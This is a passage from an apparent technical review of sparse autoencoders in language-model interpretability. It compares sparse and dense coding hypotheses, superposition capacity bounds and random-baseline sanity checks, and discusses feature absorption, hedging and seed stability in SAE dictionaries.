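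Zaher and colleagues argue that unequal training affects the exponents but not the finding that geometry predicts how they vary across layers. That is true only if the training shortfall is similar at every layer, but Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, SAEs on earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge. The variety of the training data may also matter. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models the error as depending jointly on the dictionary's width and the diversity of the activations, with diminishing returns when training reuses the same activations. The synthetic surfaces avoid this problem because every width followed the same rule and saw fresh points at each step.

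None of these experiments establishes what happens in an infinitely wide dictionary. Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that, when *k* is small, curvature leaves some error even then, because a few latents span only a flat piece of space. But as latents become denser, each point gets closer to one of them, and the distance the flat piece has to cover shrinks to zero. Their conclusion more cautiously leaves the infinite limit open.

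A rough calculation suggests how curvature could make error that is still falling look as if it has reached a floor. Covering a curved surface of *d* dimensions so that every point is within a distance *r* of some latent takes on the order of *r*<sup>−*d*</sup> latents. If only one latent is active at a time, the squared error with *n* latents is therefore about *n*<sup>−2/*d*</sup>. On a circle, tripling the number of latents cuts the error to a ninth. On a 16-dimensional surface, halving the error takes 256 times as many latents.

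The intrinsic dimensions at the six Gemma layers were between about 15 and 26, which would give exponents between 0.08 and 0.13. With at most seven widths to fit, such a slow fall could look like a floor if other parts of the error fell faster. Zaher and colleagues compared the floor with a formula made of two power laws, and the floor scored better at five of the six layers on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. This is mild evidence that the error really levels off over the widths in Gemma Scope, which go up to about a million latents.

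## Dense distributed coding as a rival hypothesis

An SAE's error may level off because part of each activation is not sparse. The rival hypothesis holds that no part is sparse and that activations are a dense distributed code, in which most directions carry information on every token and no short list of active features describes them. Neuroscientists have compared sparse and dense codes for decades, but their reasons for expecting sparsity in brains only partly apply to language models.

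### One example, three codes

Suppose neurons are either on or off and must represent 16 objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) works through a similar example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe.

Suppose there are 16 objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. A local code has one neuron for each object, such as the red circle, so it needs 16 neurons and turns on one at a time. A sparse code can use eight neurons, one for each colour and each shape, and turn on two for each object. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off values have 16 possible patterns. On average, half of its neurons are on.

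The dense code is compact but hard to read. Suppose the patterns for red objects include 0000 and 1111. To detect red, a later neuron can only compute a weighted sum of the four values and compare it with a threshold. The sums for any pattern and its opposite, such as 0110 and 1001, add up to the same total as the sums for 0000 and 1111. If the sums for 0000 and 1111 both exceed the threshold, so must the sum for at least one pattern in each of the seven other opposite pairs. The neuron then fires for at least 9 of the 16 objects, although only four are red.

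The dense code also cannot represent two objects at once. If 0011 is the red circle and 0101 is the blue square, turning on the neurons for both gives 0111, which is the pattern for some other object. Földiák, in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, compares the three codes on these and other properties:

| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items it can represent | Very low | High | Very high |
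| Items it can represent at once | Unlimited | Several | One |
| Interference between items | None | Controlled | Strong |
| Generalisation | None | Good | Good |

A language model has to fit a token's topic, grammar and position into one activation, so the most relevant property of a code is probably how many items it can represent at once.

### Sparse and mixed codes in the brain

*Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) traces one argument for sparse codes to Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1959 that the retina removes redundancy from visual input before passing it on. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he stated a more direct principle, that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons.

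Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, proposed recognising a sparse code by the high kurtosis of its neurons' responses, which are usually near zero and occasionally very large. On 55 images of natural scenes, kurtosis peaked when the code's filters had the same bandwidths as cells in the mammalian visual cortex. In 1996 Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary for small patches of natural images by minimising squared error plus a sparsity penalty, as an SAE does. The learned directions resembled the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular places and angles.

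This was good evidence for the sparse prior, because researchers could check the result against independent measurements, which SAE researchers do not have.

Brains also have limited energy, which favors sparse activity in a way that doesn't apply to language models. Ramos and colleagues cite one estimate that the brain has enough energy for at most about 15% of its neurons to be active at once, and a stricter estimate of well under 1%. In a language model running on ordinary hardware, multiplying by zero usually takes as much energy as multiplying by any other number. If the model's features are sparse, the cause must be something else, such as the statistics of text or the need to limit interference.

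Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of variables. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* calls this mixed selectivity, a term it credits to Rigotti and colleagues. The combinations are nonlinear. For example, suppose a cue and a stimulus are each +1 or −1, and an animal must respond when they match. A neuron that responds to their product separates matches from mismatches, which no threshold on a weighted sum of the two can do. According to *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, this mixing produces high-dimensional representations from which simple linear classifiers can read complex behaviour. A code that spreads information over many neurons is therefore not always hard to read. The four-neuron code is hard to read partly because it has so few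 neurons.

The same brain area can also change its code. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that over several days of learning, activity went from high-dimensional and randomly mixed to low-dimensional and structured. The structured code then helped the animals apply the learned rule to new stimuli.

### Distributed over neurons, sparse over features

A code can be distributed over neurons and still be sparse over features. For example, a feature with direction (½, ½, ½, ½) changes the activations of all four neurons, but a token that contains only this feature can still be described by that one feature. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore does not distinguish between the two hypotheses. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds two causes of polysemanticity that do not require sparse features: nonlinear features and compositional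 codes without features.

Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out that an invertible linear map can make a code look much more or less sparse without changing what a linear readout can extract from it. They suggest that one could define a code's sparseness as the highest value any such map can achieve. Under this definition, the dense hypothesis is that no set of directions makes the activations sparse, so the failure of one SAE does not prove it. But a large enough dictionary can make any data look sparse, so the hypothesis is only meaningful for dictionaries of limited size.

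Olah argues that people use "distributed" for two strategies, composition and superposition. The eight-neuron code uses composition, because it builds each object from a colour and a shape. The four-neuron code uses superposition, because it uses overlapping patterns to represent more items than it has neurons. The strategies compete for the same space, which for *m* on-off neurons contains 2<sup>*m*</sup> patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If only one item occurs at a time, the neurons can represent up to 2<sup>*m*</sup> items. Sparse features fall between these extremes, because several can occur together but most combinations never do.

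### Why superposition needs sparsity

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show how one point can have several descriptions. Suppose red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours does not move the point. Dark red, with strengths (⅓, 0, 0), and salmon, with strengths (1, ⅔, ⅔), are therefore the same point. If at most two of the three colours can be present, each point has only one description, but the code can no longer represent salmon.

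Elhage and colleagues studied when a network prefers to overlap features. In their smallest case, the network has one number in which to store two features, which it then reads through a ReLU. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the network stores only one feature, its best guess for the other is the mean, and the squared error is the variance:

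$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Alternatively, the network can store the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂. It then makes an error only when both features are present. It misses the weaker one and reads the stronger one too low by the same amount, which gives an average squared error of

$$\frac{p^2}{3}$$

If both features matter equally, overlapping them is better when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. Overlapping reduces the error about ninefold at *p* = 0.1, but quadruples it when both features are always present.

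Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this problem and found that the best solution changes abruptly, which they call a phase change, as the features become rarer or the second feature becomes more important. The same trade-off explains why their networks gave dense features perpendicular directions and dropped those that did not fit.

Superposition limits dense coding but does not rule it out. A language model with 2,304-dimensional activations could use all of its dimensions to represent 2,304 variables that are present on every token, but it could not represent a million such variables this way.

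### How many active features fit

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rough capacity. If *n* features have random directions in *d* dimensions and *k* of them are active, one can recover their strengths when

$$d > 2k \ln\frac{n}{k}$$

The term *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is approximately the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the active features, so the required number of dimensions grows with the number of possible combinations. The formula gives these requirements:

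| Active features | Dimensions needed for 1 million features | Dimensions needed for 10 million features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 990 | 1,220 |
| 100 | 1,840 | 2,300 |
| 200 | 3,410 | 4,330 |

Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, has room for about 130 features to be active at once out of a million, or 100 out of ten million. The total number of features matters much less than how many are active at once.

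This capacity assumes a powerful decoder. Princeton University's *The physics of representations* describes the standard approach, which searches for the best sparse code separately for each input, in many small steps. A neuron in the next layer of a language model, like an SAE latent, must decode in only one step.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed when a single ReLU step can recover features that are either on or off. If the active features are random and the directions overlap little, the network can identify them when the average number active is at most on the order of *d*/log *n*. If it must succeed for every possible set of active features, the limit is about √*d* for the most evenly spaced directions and √(*d*/log *n*) for random ones. For a million features in Gemma 2 2B, these expressions give about 170, 48 and 13, but they omit constant factors that could change the numbers considerably.

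The Gemma Scope SAEs mentioned earlier have an L0 between 38 and 121, which is within the capacity for random combinations. The sparse model is therefore possible for Gemma, but this doesn't show that it is correct, because researchers set the L0. The true number of active features could be higher if the reconstruction error contains more of them.

What happens when features do not fit? Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 features, with 50 active on average. All of the features were equally common and equally important. Narrow networks nevertheless represented some of them well and ignored the others. As the width grew, the number of represented features rose until the network included all of them. The width at which this happened grew roughly in proportion to

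$$E \ln\frac{n}{E}$$

where *E* is the average number of active features. This is the same dependence as in compressed sensing.

Below the transition, the error grew in proportion to *E* and hardly depended on width. Above it, the error grew approximately with *E*² and fell in inverse proportion to width. When some features were more common than others, networks represented the common ones first and needed more width to represent every feature.

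If language models behave like these networks, they would respond to having too many features by dropping the rarer ones rather than switching to a dense code. But the experiment used sparse features that the network could store only as directions, so it cannot show which kind of code a language model would learn from text.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses make different predictions about four measurements:

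| Measurement | Sparse linear features | Dense distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Projections onto the best directions | Mostly near zero, with rare large values | Close to Gaussian |
| Error as L0 rises from a small value | Falls quickly, then flattens once L0 reaches the number of features present | Falls slowly, without a clear bend |
| Removing one direction | Large effect on a few tokens | Small effect on most tokens |
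| Dictionaries from different random seeds | Mostly the same directions | Mostly different directions |

The heavy tails that Field proposed as a signature of sparse codes can be hard to see in superposition. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is 0 for a Gaussian. It is 95 for a feature that is on for 1% of tokens and off otherwise. But the projection onto the feature's direction also includes interference from other features. If the interference is Gaussian and accounts for 90% of the projection's variance, the excess kurtosis drops to 0.95. At 99%, it is about 0.01, and the projection is practically indistinguishable from a Gaussian.

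Heavy tails can also occur without sparse features. Suppose activations are Gaussian, with a standard deviation in every direction of 1 on half of the tokens and 3 on the other half. Every projection then has an excess kurtosis of 1.9. A more useful test is whether a few directions have much heavier tails than the rest.

Earlier experiments found that SAEs trained with different seeds share many directions, but far from all of them, which matches neither prediction well. The evidence from the third measurement is also mixed. Removing the low-rank dense component of Gemma 2 2B raised the loss far more than removing hundreds of sparse latents aligned with it.

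In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared standard measures for SAEs on vision models, including sparsity, reconstruction and overlap between directions, with how well a language model could explain the latents. None of these scores tracked the others. They argue that a large, nearly perpendicular dictionary with few active latents may be necessary for latents to match human concepts but is not sufficient.

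### The case of reasoning

Dense coding seems most plausible for properties that take many different forms, such as reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* argues that a sparsity penalty would make an SAE miss such a property and learn its superficial signs instead.

The argument uses a simple model of the activation on a piece of reasoning:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

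Here *v*₁ is a fixed cue, such as a direction for the word "wait", and *g* is a Gaussian component that varies between pieces of reasoning. The variance of *g* totals 1 and is spread evenly over *m* other dimensions. The dictionary contains *v*₁ and *m* directions that span those dimensions, all perpendicular to one another, so any loss must come from the L1 penalty.

The penalty reduces each latent by *λ*/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The varying part has *m* coordinates with a typical size of *b*/√*m*. The more dimensions it has, the smaller each coordinate becomes, and the fewer survive. The paper proves that the average squared length that survives is at most

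$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

For example, let *a* and *b* be 1 and *λ* be 0.5. The penalty reduces the cue from 1 to 0.75. If the varying component has 16 dimensions, at most 48% of its squared length survives. If it has 100 dimensions, at most 1.4% survives, even though the component is as long as the cue on average. In the 100-dimension case, an SAE would have a clear latent for "wait" and almost nothing for the varying component.

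The researchers looked for this pattern in 22 combinations of language model, layer and data set, including Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained to reason. In each, they selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent into ordinary text. This produced statistically significant activation in 45–90% of the latents.

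For the remaining latents, they used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might activate a latent, and reworded passages of reasoning so that the latent might not activate. None of the 248 latents they tested this way met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic tone.

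They also strengthened three of the selected latents in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The two largest drops show that these directions can affect the model, but strong steering in an unrelated direction might also damage its answers.

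The results are strong evidence against interpreting these latents as reasoning features, but weaker evidence that language models represent reasoning densely. A model may instead represent reasoning with many sparse features, each for a particular kind of step, or it may have no general variable for reasoning. The criteria were also strict, since a determined search would probably find some counterexamples even for a latent with a simpler meaning. The researchers say that reasoning could be distributed over many features or represented nonlinearly. The Gemma 3 SAEs also had only 16,384 latents, so a wider dictionary might contain better candidates.

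### Sparsity found without trusting SAEs

A method that does not impose sparsity would give better evidence for it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, which are part of the model and do not depend on an SAE. Each MLP block computes thousands of neuron activations and adds a weighted sum of them to the residual stream.

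Their task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct form, kept only the most important neurons, and set the others to their average values. Faithfulness is how much of the preference remains, with 1 meaning all of it. Completeness is how much remains when the important neurons are set to their averages instead, so it should be close to 0.

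About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token. SAEs trained on the same blocks needed a similar number of latents, while the individual coordinates of the MLP blocks' output, which have no nonlinearity of their own, required about a hundred times as many units. A more accurate method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents.

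Arora and colleagues then studied questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons and sorted 23 with clear descriptions into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Changing the strength of a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state.

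These results match the sparse prediction that a few directions have large and specific effects. They also show that one can find such directions without training a sparse dictionary. But the experiment measures how many neurons matter for one choice, not how many are active on a token. If a thousand neurons encoded the style of a text on every token, the test would miss them, because style does not change which verb form is correct. The circuits therefore show that the model can isolate particular variables, but not that its whole activation consists of only a few of them. These neurons are also in the MLP blocks, whereas most SAEs operate on the residual stream.

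Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, tested how useful sparse codes are for search. They took models that turn texts into dense vectors for a search engine to compare, and trained SAEs on the models' vectors for single tokens, with 32,768 latents and 16 active at a time. They treated the latents as words and ranked documents with BM25, a classical formula that rewards rare words shared by the query and the document.

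On the two models that normally compare a single vector per text, searching with SAE latents matched or beat the models' own search method, even though the SAEs were not trained on search data. Allowing more active latents in training did not noticeably improve the results. The number of documents containing each latent also roughly followed the pattern of word frequencies, with a few very common latents and many rare ones.

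The search results are useful evidence because, unlike an SAE's own scores, they do not reward sparsity. But a dense vector can also yield a useful sparse code. Ramos and colleagues describe a baseline that multiplies the input by a random matrix, divides the resulting values into groups and keeps the largest value in each group. The code is sparse by construction, and random projections tend to preserve the distances between inputs. Good search results alone therefore do not show that the original vectors were sparse. The word-like frequencies are harder to explain this way, because latents trained on a round Gaussian cloud should all be active about equally often.

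### When only some features are sparse

An intermediate view is that some features are sparse and linear while others are not. In a 2024 essay, Lewis Smith accepts that language models represent some features as directions but doubts that they represent everything this way. Successful interventions on single directions, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, cannot settle the question, because researchers look for directions and rarely report the variables for which they found none.

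To be testable, this view has to specify how much of the activation is sparse. One way is to add a dense term to the assumed model:

$$x = b + \sum_i a_i f_i + D y + \varepsilon$$

The columns of *D* are *m* directions and *y* is a list of *m* numbers, most of them far from zero on every token. The purely sparse model is the case *m* = 0. In the purely dense model, *D* spans all dimensions and the sum is empty. The dense latents in Gemma 2 2B suggest that *m* is at least a few dozen, and the nonlinear error might add more.

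If the dense directions are perpendicular to the sparse ones, each dense variable uses up one dimension, and the capacity rule limits how many sparse features can be active in the dimensions that remain. With 100 dense variables, Gemma 2 2B would have room for about 120 active features out of a million. With 1,000, it would have room for about 70. Measuring *m*, the number of dense variables, would therefore give an upper limit on the number of active sparse features, and measuring that number would give an upper limit on *m*.

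Researchers could test the mixed view against a purely sparse one by keeping the SAE's reconstruction of an activation and replacing the remainder with the remainder from a different token. If the remainder is noise that the model ignores, the swap should not hurt the model's performance. If it consists of sparse features that the SAE has not learned, the damage should shrink as the dictionary grows and be concentrated on tokens with rare features. If it contains dense information, the damage should persist in wider dictionaries and affect most tokens. The verb-agreement experiment on Gemma 2 2B made a similar swap but did not measure how the effect changes with dictionary width.

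The mixed view is distinguishable from a purely dense one only if the sparse part does better than a dictionary trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance. The directions to count are those that recur across seeds, have unusually heavy tails, and change the model's behaviour only on the tokens where they are active when they are removed. The share of the model's loss that depends on these directions would then estimate how much of its representation is sparse.

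## Tests with random baselines and synthetic data

An SAE's scores are evidence for sparse features only if the SAE would score worse without them. If its latents look interpretable, but latents trained on data without sparse features look just as interpretable, their interpretability is no evidence of sparsity. Researchers have checked this with several controls, each of which removes something different:

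| Control | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian vectors | Sparse features | Mean and overall variance |
| Language model with random weights | Everything the model learned | The text and the architecture |
| SAE with frozen random parts | Some of what the SAE learned | The real activations |

Researchers also test SAEs on synthetic activations built from sparse features they choose. If an SAE fails to find those features, the cause cannot be that the data lack them.

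### Gaussian vectors

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They used an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each vector, rather than an SAE. They estimated the number of active features by dividing the final loss by the product of the sparsity weight *λ* and the average size of the largest feature strength. If the reconstruction is perfect, a vector with strengths 2, 1 and 1 counts as 4/2 = 2 features. On synthetic sparse data, the estimate was close to the true number up to about 20 active features, then levelled off.

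They applied this to token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, in three families of language models. The estimates were much lower than those for Gaussian noise. They also estimated that activations in later layers of four BERT models were sparse.

The noise, however, had the same variance in every direction, unlike activations. This difference alone can make activations look sparser. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component (PC1) contained at least 70% of the variance. A Gaussian with the same covariance would have the same PC1, and two latents pointing in opposite directions could reconstruct that component with only one active at a time. An SAE could therefore explain 70% of the Gaussian's variance at an L0 of 1, although the data contain no sparse features. In noise with equal variance in 768 dimensions, each direction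 contains only 0.13% of the variance.

A fair control would be a Gaussian with the covariance of real activations. Deng, Tao and Benton did not use one for the embeddings.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In one kind of copy, they redrew every weight from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the other weights. They also ran the trained models on noise, replacing each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token occurred.

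To score interpretability, they sampled 100 latents per SAE and tested how well a language model could use a description of each latent to recognise the tokens that activated it. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the scores for noise were close to chance. Reconstruction error was also often similar for trained and random weights. In the smallest models, random weights gave lower interpretability scores, as Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model.

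A random network can produce interpretable latents because its input is still text. Each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, which is a sparse code. If the embeddings are sums *Dz* with a sparse *z*, multiplying them by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse *z*. Latents in the random networks tended to be active on one or a few tokens. A latent like this, such as one for the word "bank", is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about banks. Latents in later layers of the trained networks were active on a wider variety of tokens.

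The similar interpretability scores for random and trained networks are weak evidence against sparse features, because the random networks may contain them too. But the similarity shows that a high score does not imply that the model learned the features.

A smaller experiment by Heap and colleagues gives more reason to doubt the sparse hypothesis. They passed two kinds of vectors through a random two-layer network with a ReLU: sparse sums, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. SAEs trained on the input vectors needed much denser codes for the noise than for the sparse sums, but the difference was small for SAEs trained on the network's outputs. A nonlinear layer can thus allow an SAE to find sparse codes for data without sparse features, and every block of a language model contains nonlinear steps.

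### SAEs with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted how parts of the SAE could learn. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens, and compared them with three baselines. The first kept the decoder directions fixed at random values. The second required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third kept the encoder directions fixed at random values.

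They compared explained variance, interpretability, probing and editing. Probing measured how accurately the single best latent could identify a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment. Guessing scores 0.5. Editing measured whether swapping latents could change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there.

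Their headline comparison is close. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 on probing, against 0.72, and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. But no single baseline achieved all of these. The full results for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, show larger gaps:

| SAE, at an L0 of 160 | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
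|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen, directions equally likely | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Decoder frozen, directions with the activations' covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from a frozen decoder that did badly on editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from a decoder that could still change during training. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, with three seeds each, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

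Some of the ties on editing are also uninformative. One frozen SAE on Llama 3 8B explained no variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing preserves all the other facts, so a score near 0.5 probably means the edits had little effect.

The most successful baseline, whose decoder could move, is far from random. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, so it could be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so each latent can add a substantial amount of a real feature to the reconstruction, and its encoder direction is free to match the feature exactly. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction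 has a chance of less than 10<sup>−300</sup> of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, which rules out a close match but not a partial one. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves room for only 0.31 of a feature, explained variance fell to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and editing to 0.68.

The completely frozen decoders are a cleaner test. They show that probing scores are poor evidence of learned features, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. Explained variance was 0.43 with random directions, 0.57 with random directions that had the covariance of the activations, and 0.85 with full training. Training therefore finds better directions than random sampling with the right covariance does. This does not show that the activations are sparse, because training would probably improve on random directions for Gaussian data too.

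### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs find known features in synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with the correct width and L0. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct activations using only the first part of the dictionary, for several sizes of that part.

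When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. A feature counted as recovered if a latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding only 3. When some features were much more common than others, as one would expect in text, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

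These numbers overstate the failure, because the SAEs found mostly the common features and so missed a smaller share of feature occurrences than of features. Feature frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. As a result, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%.

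The synthetic data were also unusually crowded. By the capacity rule from compressed sensing, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions, and these activations had 100. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder because their features are correlated, but by the same rule Gemma 2 2B is probably much less crowded. Crowding does not fully explain the failures, because TopK found nearly all of the equally common features in the same space. The data therefore contained enough information to determine the directions, but the other SAEs did not recover them.

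*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active per sample, well within the capacity of that space. A few features are common and most are rare. Two-thirds of the features form trees, in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only if its parent "animal" is, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" are never active together. Features are otherwise only weakly correlated.

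The SAEs had 4,096 latents, too few to represent every feature, because SAEs for real language models are probably also too narrow. Each latent's score was the F1 with which its activity predicted the presence of the feature it matched best. F1 combines the share of a latent's detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear readout could recover information that the SAEs missed.

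Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in SAEs and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that SAEs can fail when the hypothesis is true, so their failures on real activations do not refute it. Those failures could also have causes that the synthetic data leave out, such as dense or curved features.

In the same benchmark, SAEs that used matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time as gradient pursuit does, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less variance, while the matching pursuit SAEs explained more but recovered the features less well. Those SAEs were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. A more powerful encoder can therefore lower the reconstruction error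 without bringing the dictionary closer to the true features.

### Why SAEs mix sparse features

Features arranged in a tree cause a failure that researchers call feature absorption. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular unit directions *p* and *c*, so a token about a cat has activation *p* and a token about a dog has activation *p* + *c*. An SAE with one latent for each feature uses two latents for a dog. Another SAE can have a "dog" latent with the direction of *p* + *c* and an "animal" latent that stays off for dogs. Both SAEs reconstruct every token perfectly, but the second uses only one latent for a dog. Its L1 penalty is also lower, because that latent's value is 1.41, while the first SAE's two values add up to 2.

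A one-step encoder can implement this. If the "animal" latent's encoder direction is *p* − *c*, its value is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, so it looks like an "animal" latent but misses every dog. Here the sparsity penalty causes the error, even though the features are sparse. Matryoshka SAEs counteract this error because they also train a small part of the dictionary, without the "dog" latent, to reconstruct dogs on its own. This may explain why they did best at detecting features while explaining less variance than other SAEs.

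A small dictionary or a low L0 can make an SAE mix features, as in Mencattini and colleagues' examples, and correlations determine how. The result is called feature hedging. Suppose an SAE has a latent for A but cannot also use one for B. If both features have strength 1 when present, the best decoder vector for the latent is the difference between the average activation with A and the average without it:

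$$w = f_A + \big(P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\big)\, f_B$$

For example, let A and B each be present on 40% of tokens. If B is present on 60% of the tokens with A, it is present on 27% of the tokens without A, so the latent includes 0.33 of B's direction. If B is present on only 20% of the tokens with A, it is present on 53% of the tokens without A, and the latent includes −0.33 of B's direction. The latent points along A alone only if A and B are independent.

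Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that setting L0 slightly too low can make an SAE mix correlated features. They made activations from five perpendicular features, the first of which was correlated with each of the others. Each feature was present on 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the features exactly. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation. By this logic, a latent for French poetry in a language model might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely occur together.

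In a larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. The paper also proves that, when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, while at 5 every latent was wrong. SAEs that began with a high L0 and moved down to 11 learned the right features, but SAEs that began too low did not fully recover.

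This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, by their error at a given L0, because the correct dictionary can have a higher error than an incorrect one. If activations are sparse sums, there is a correct L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find it. Their method averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions and picks the L0 at which this average is lowest, because mixed latents overlap with one another. On synthetic data, the minimum was at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 it picked coincided with the best probing scores, and they conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

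If they are right, activations are less sparse than those SAEs suggest. But the method assumes that a correct L0 exists. A minimum in Gemma would be evidence of sparse structure only if dense data with the same covariance did not produce one too.

### What changes with the random seed

If the data determined the dictionary, SAEs trained from different random starting points should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the latents of two SAEs to maximize the total similarity between partners. Many pairs did not match. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, puts the shared portion at about 30%. SAEs trained on smaller language models tended to share more latents, as did smaller SAEs trained on the same model.

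In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent of one SAE had a match in the others (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% were unstable.

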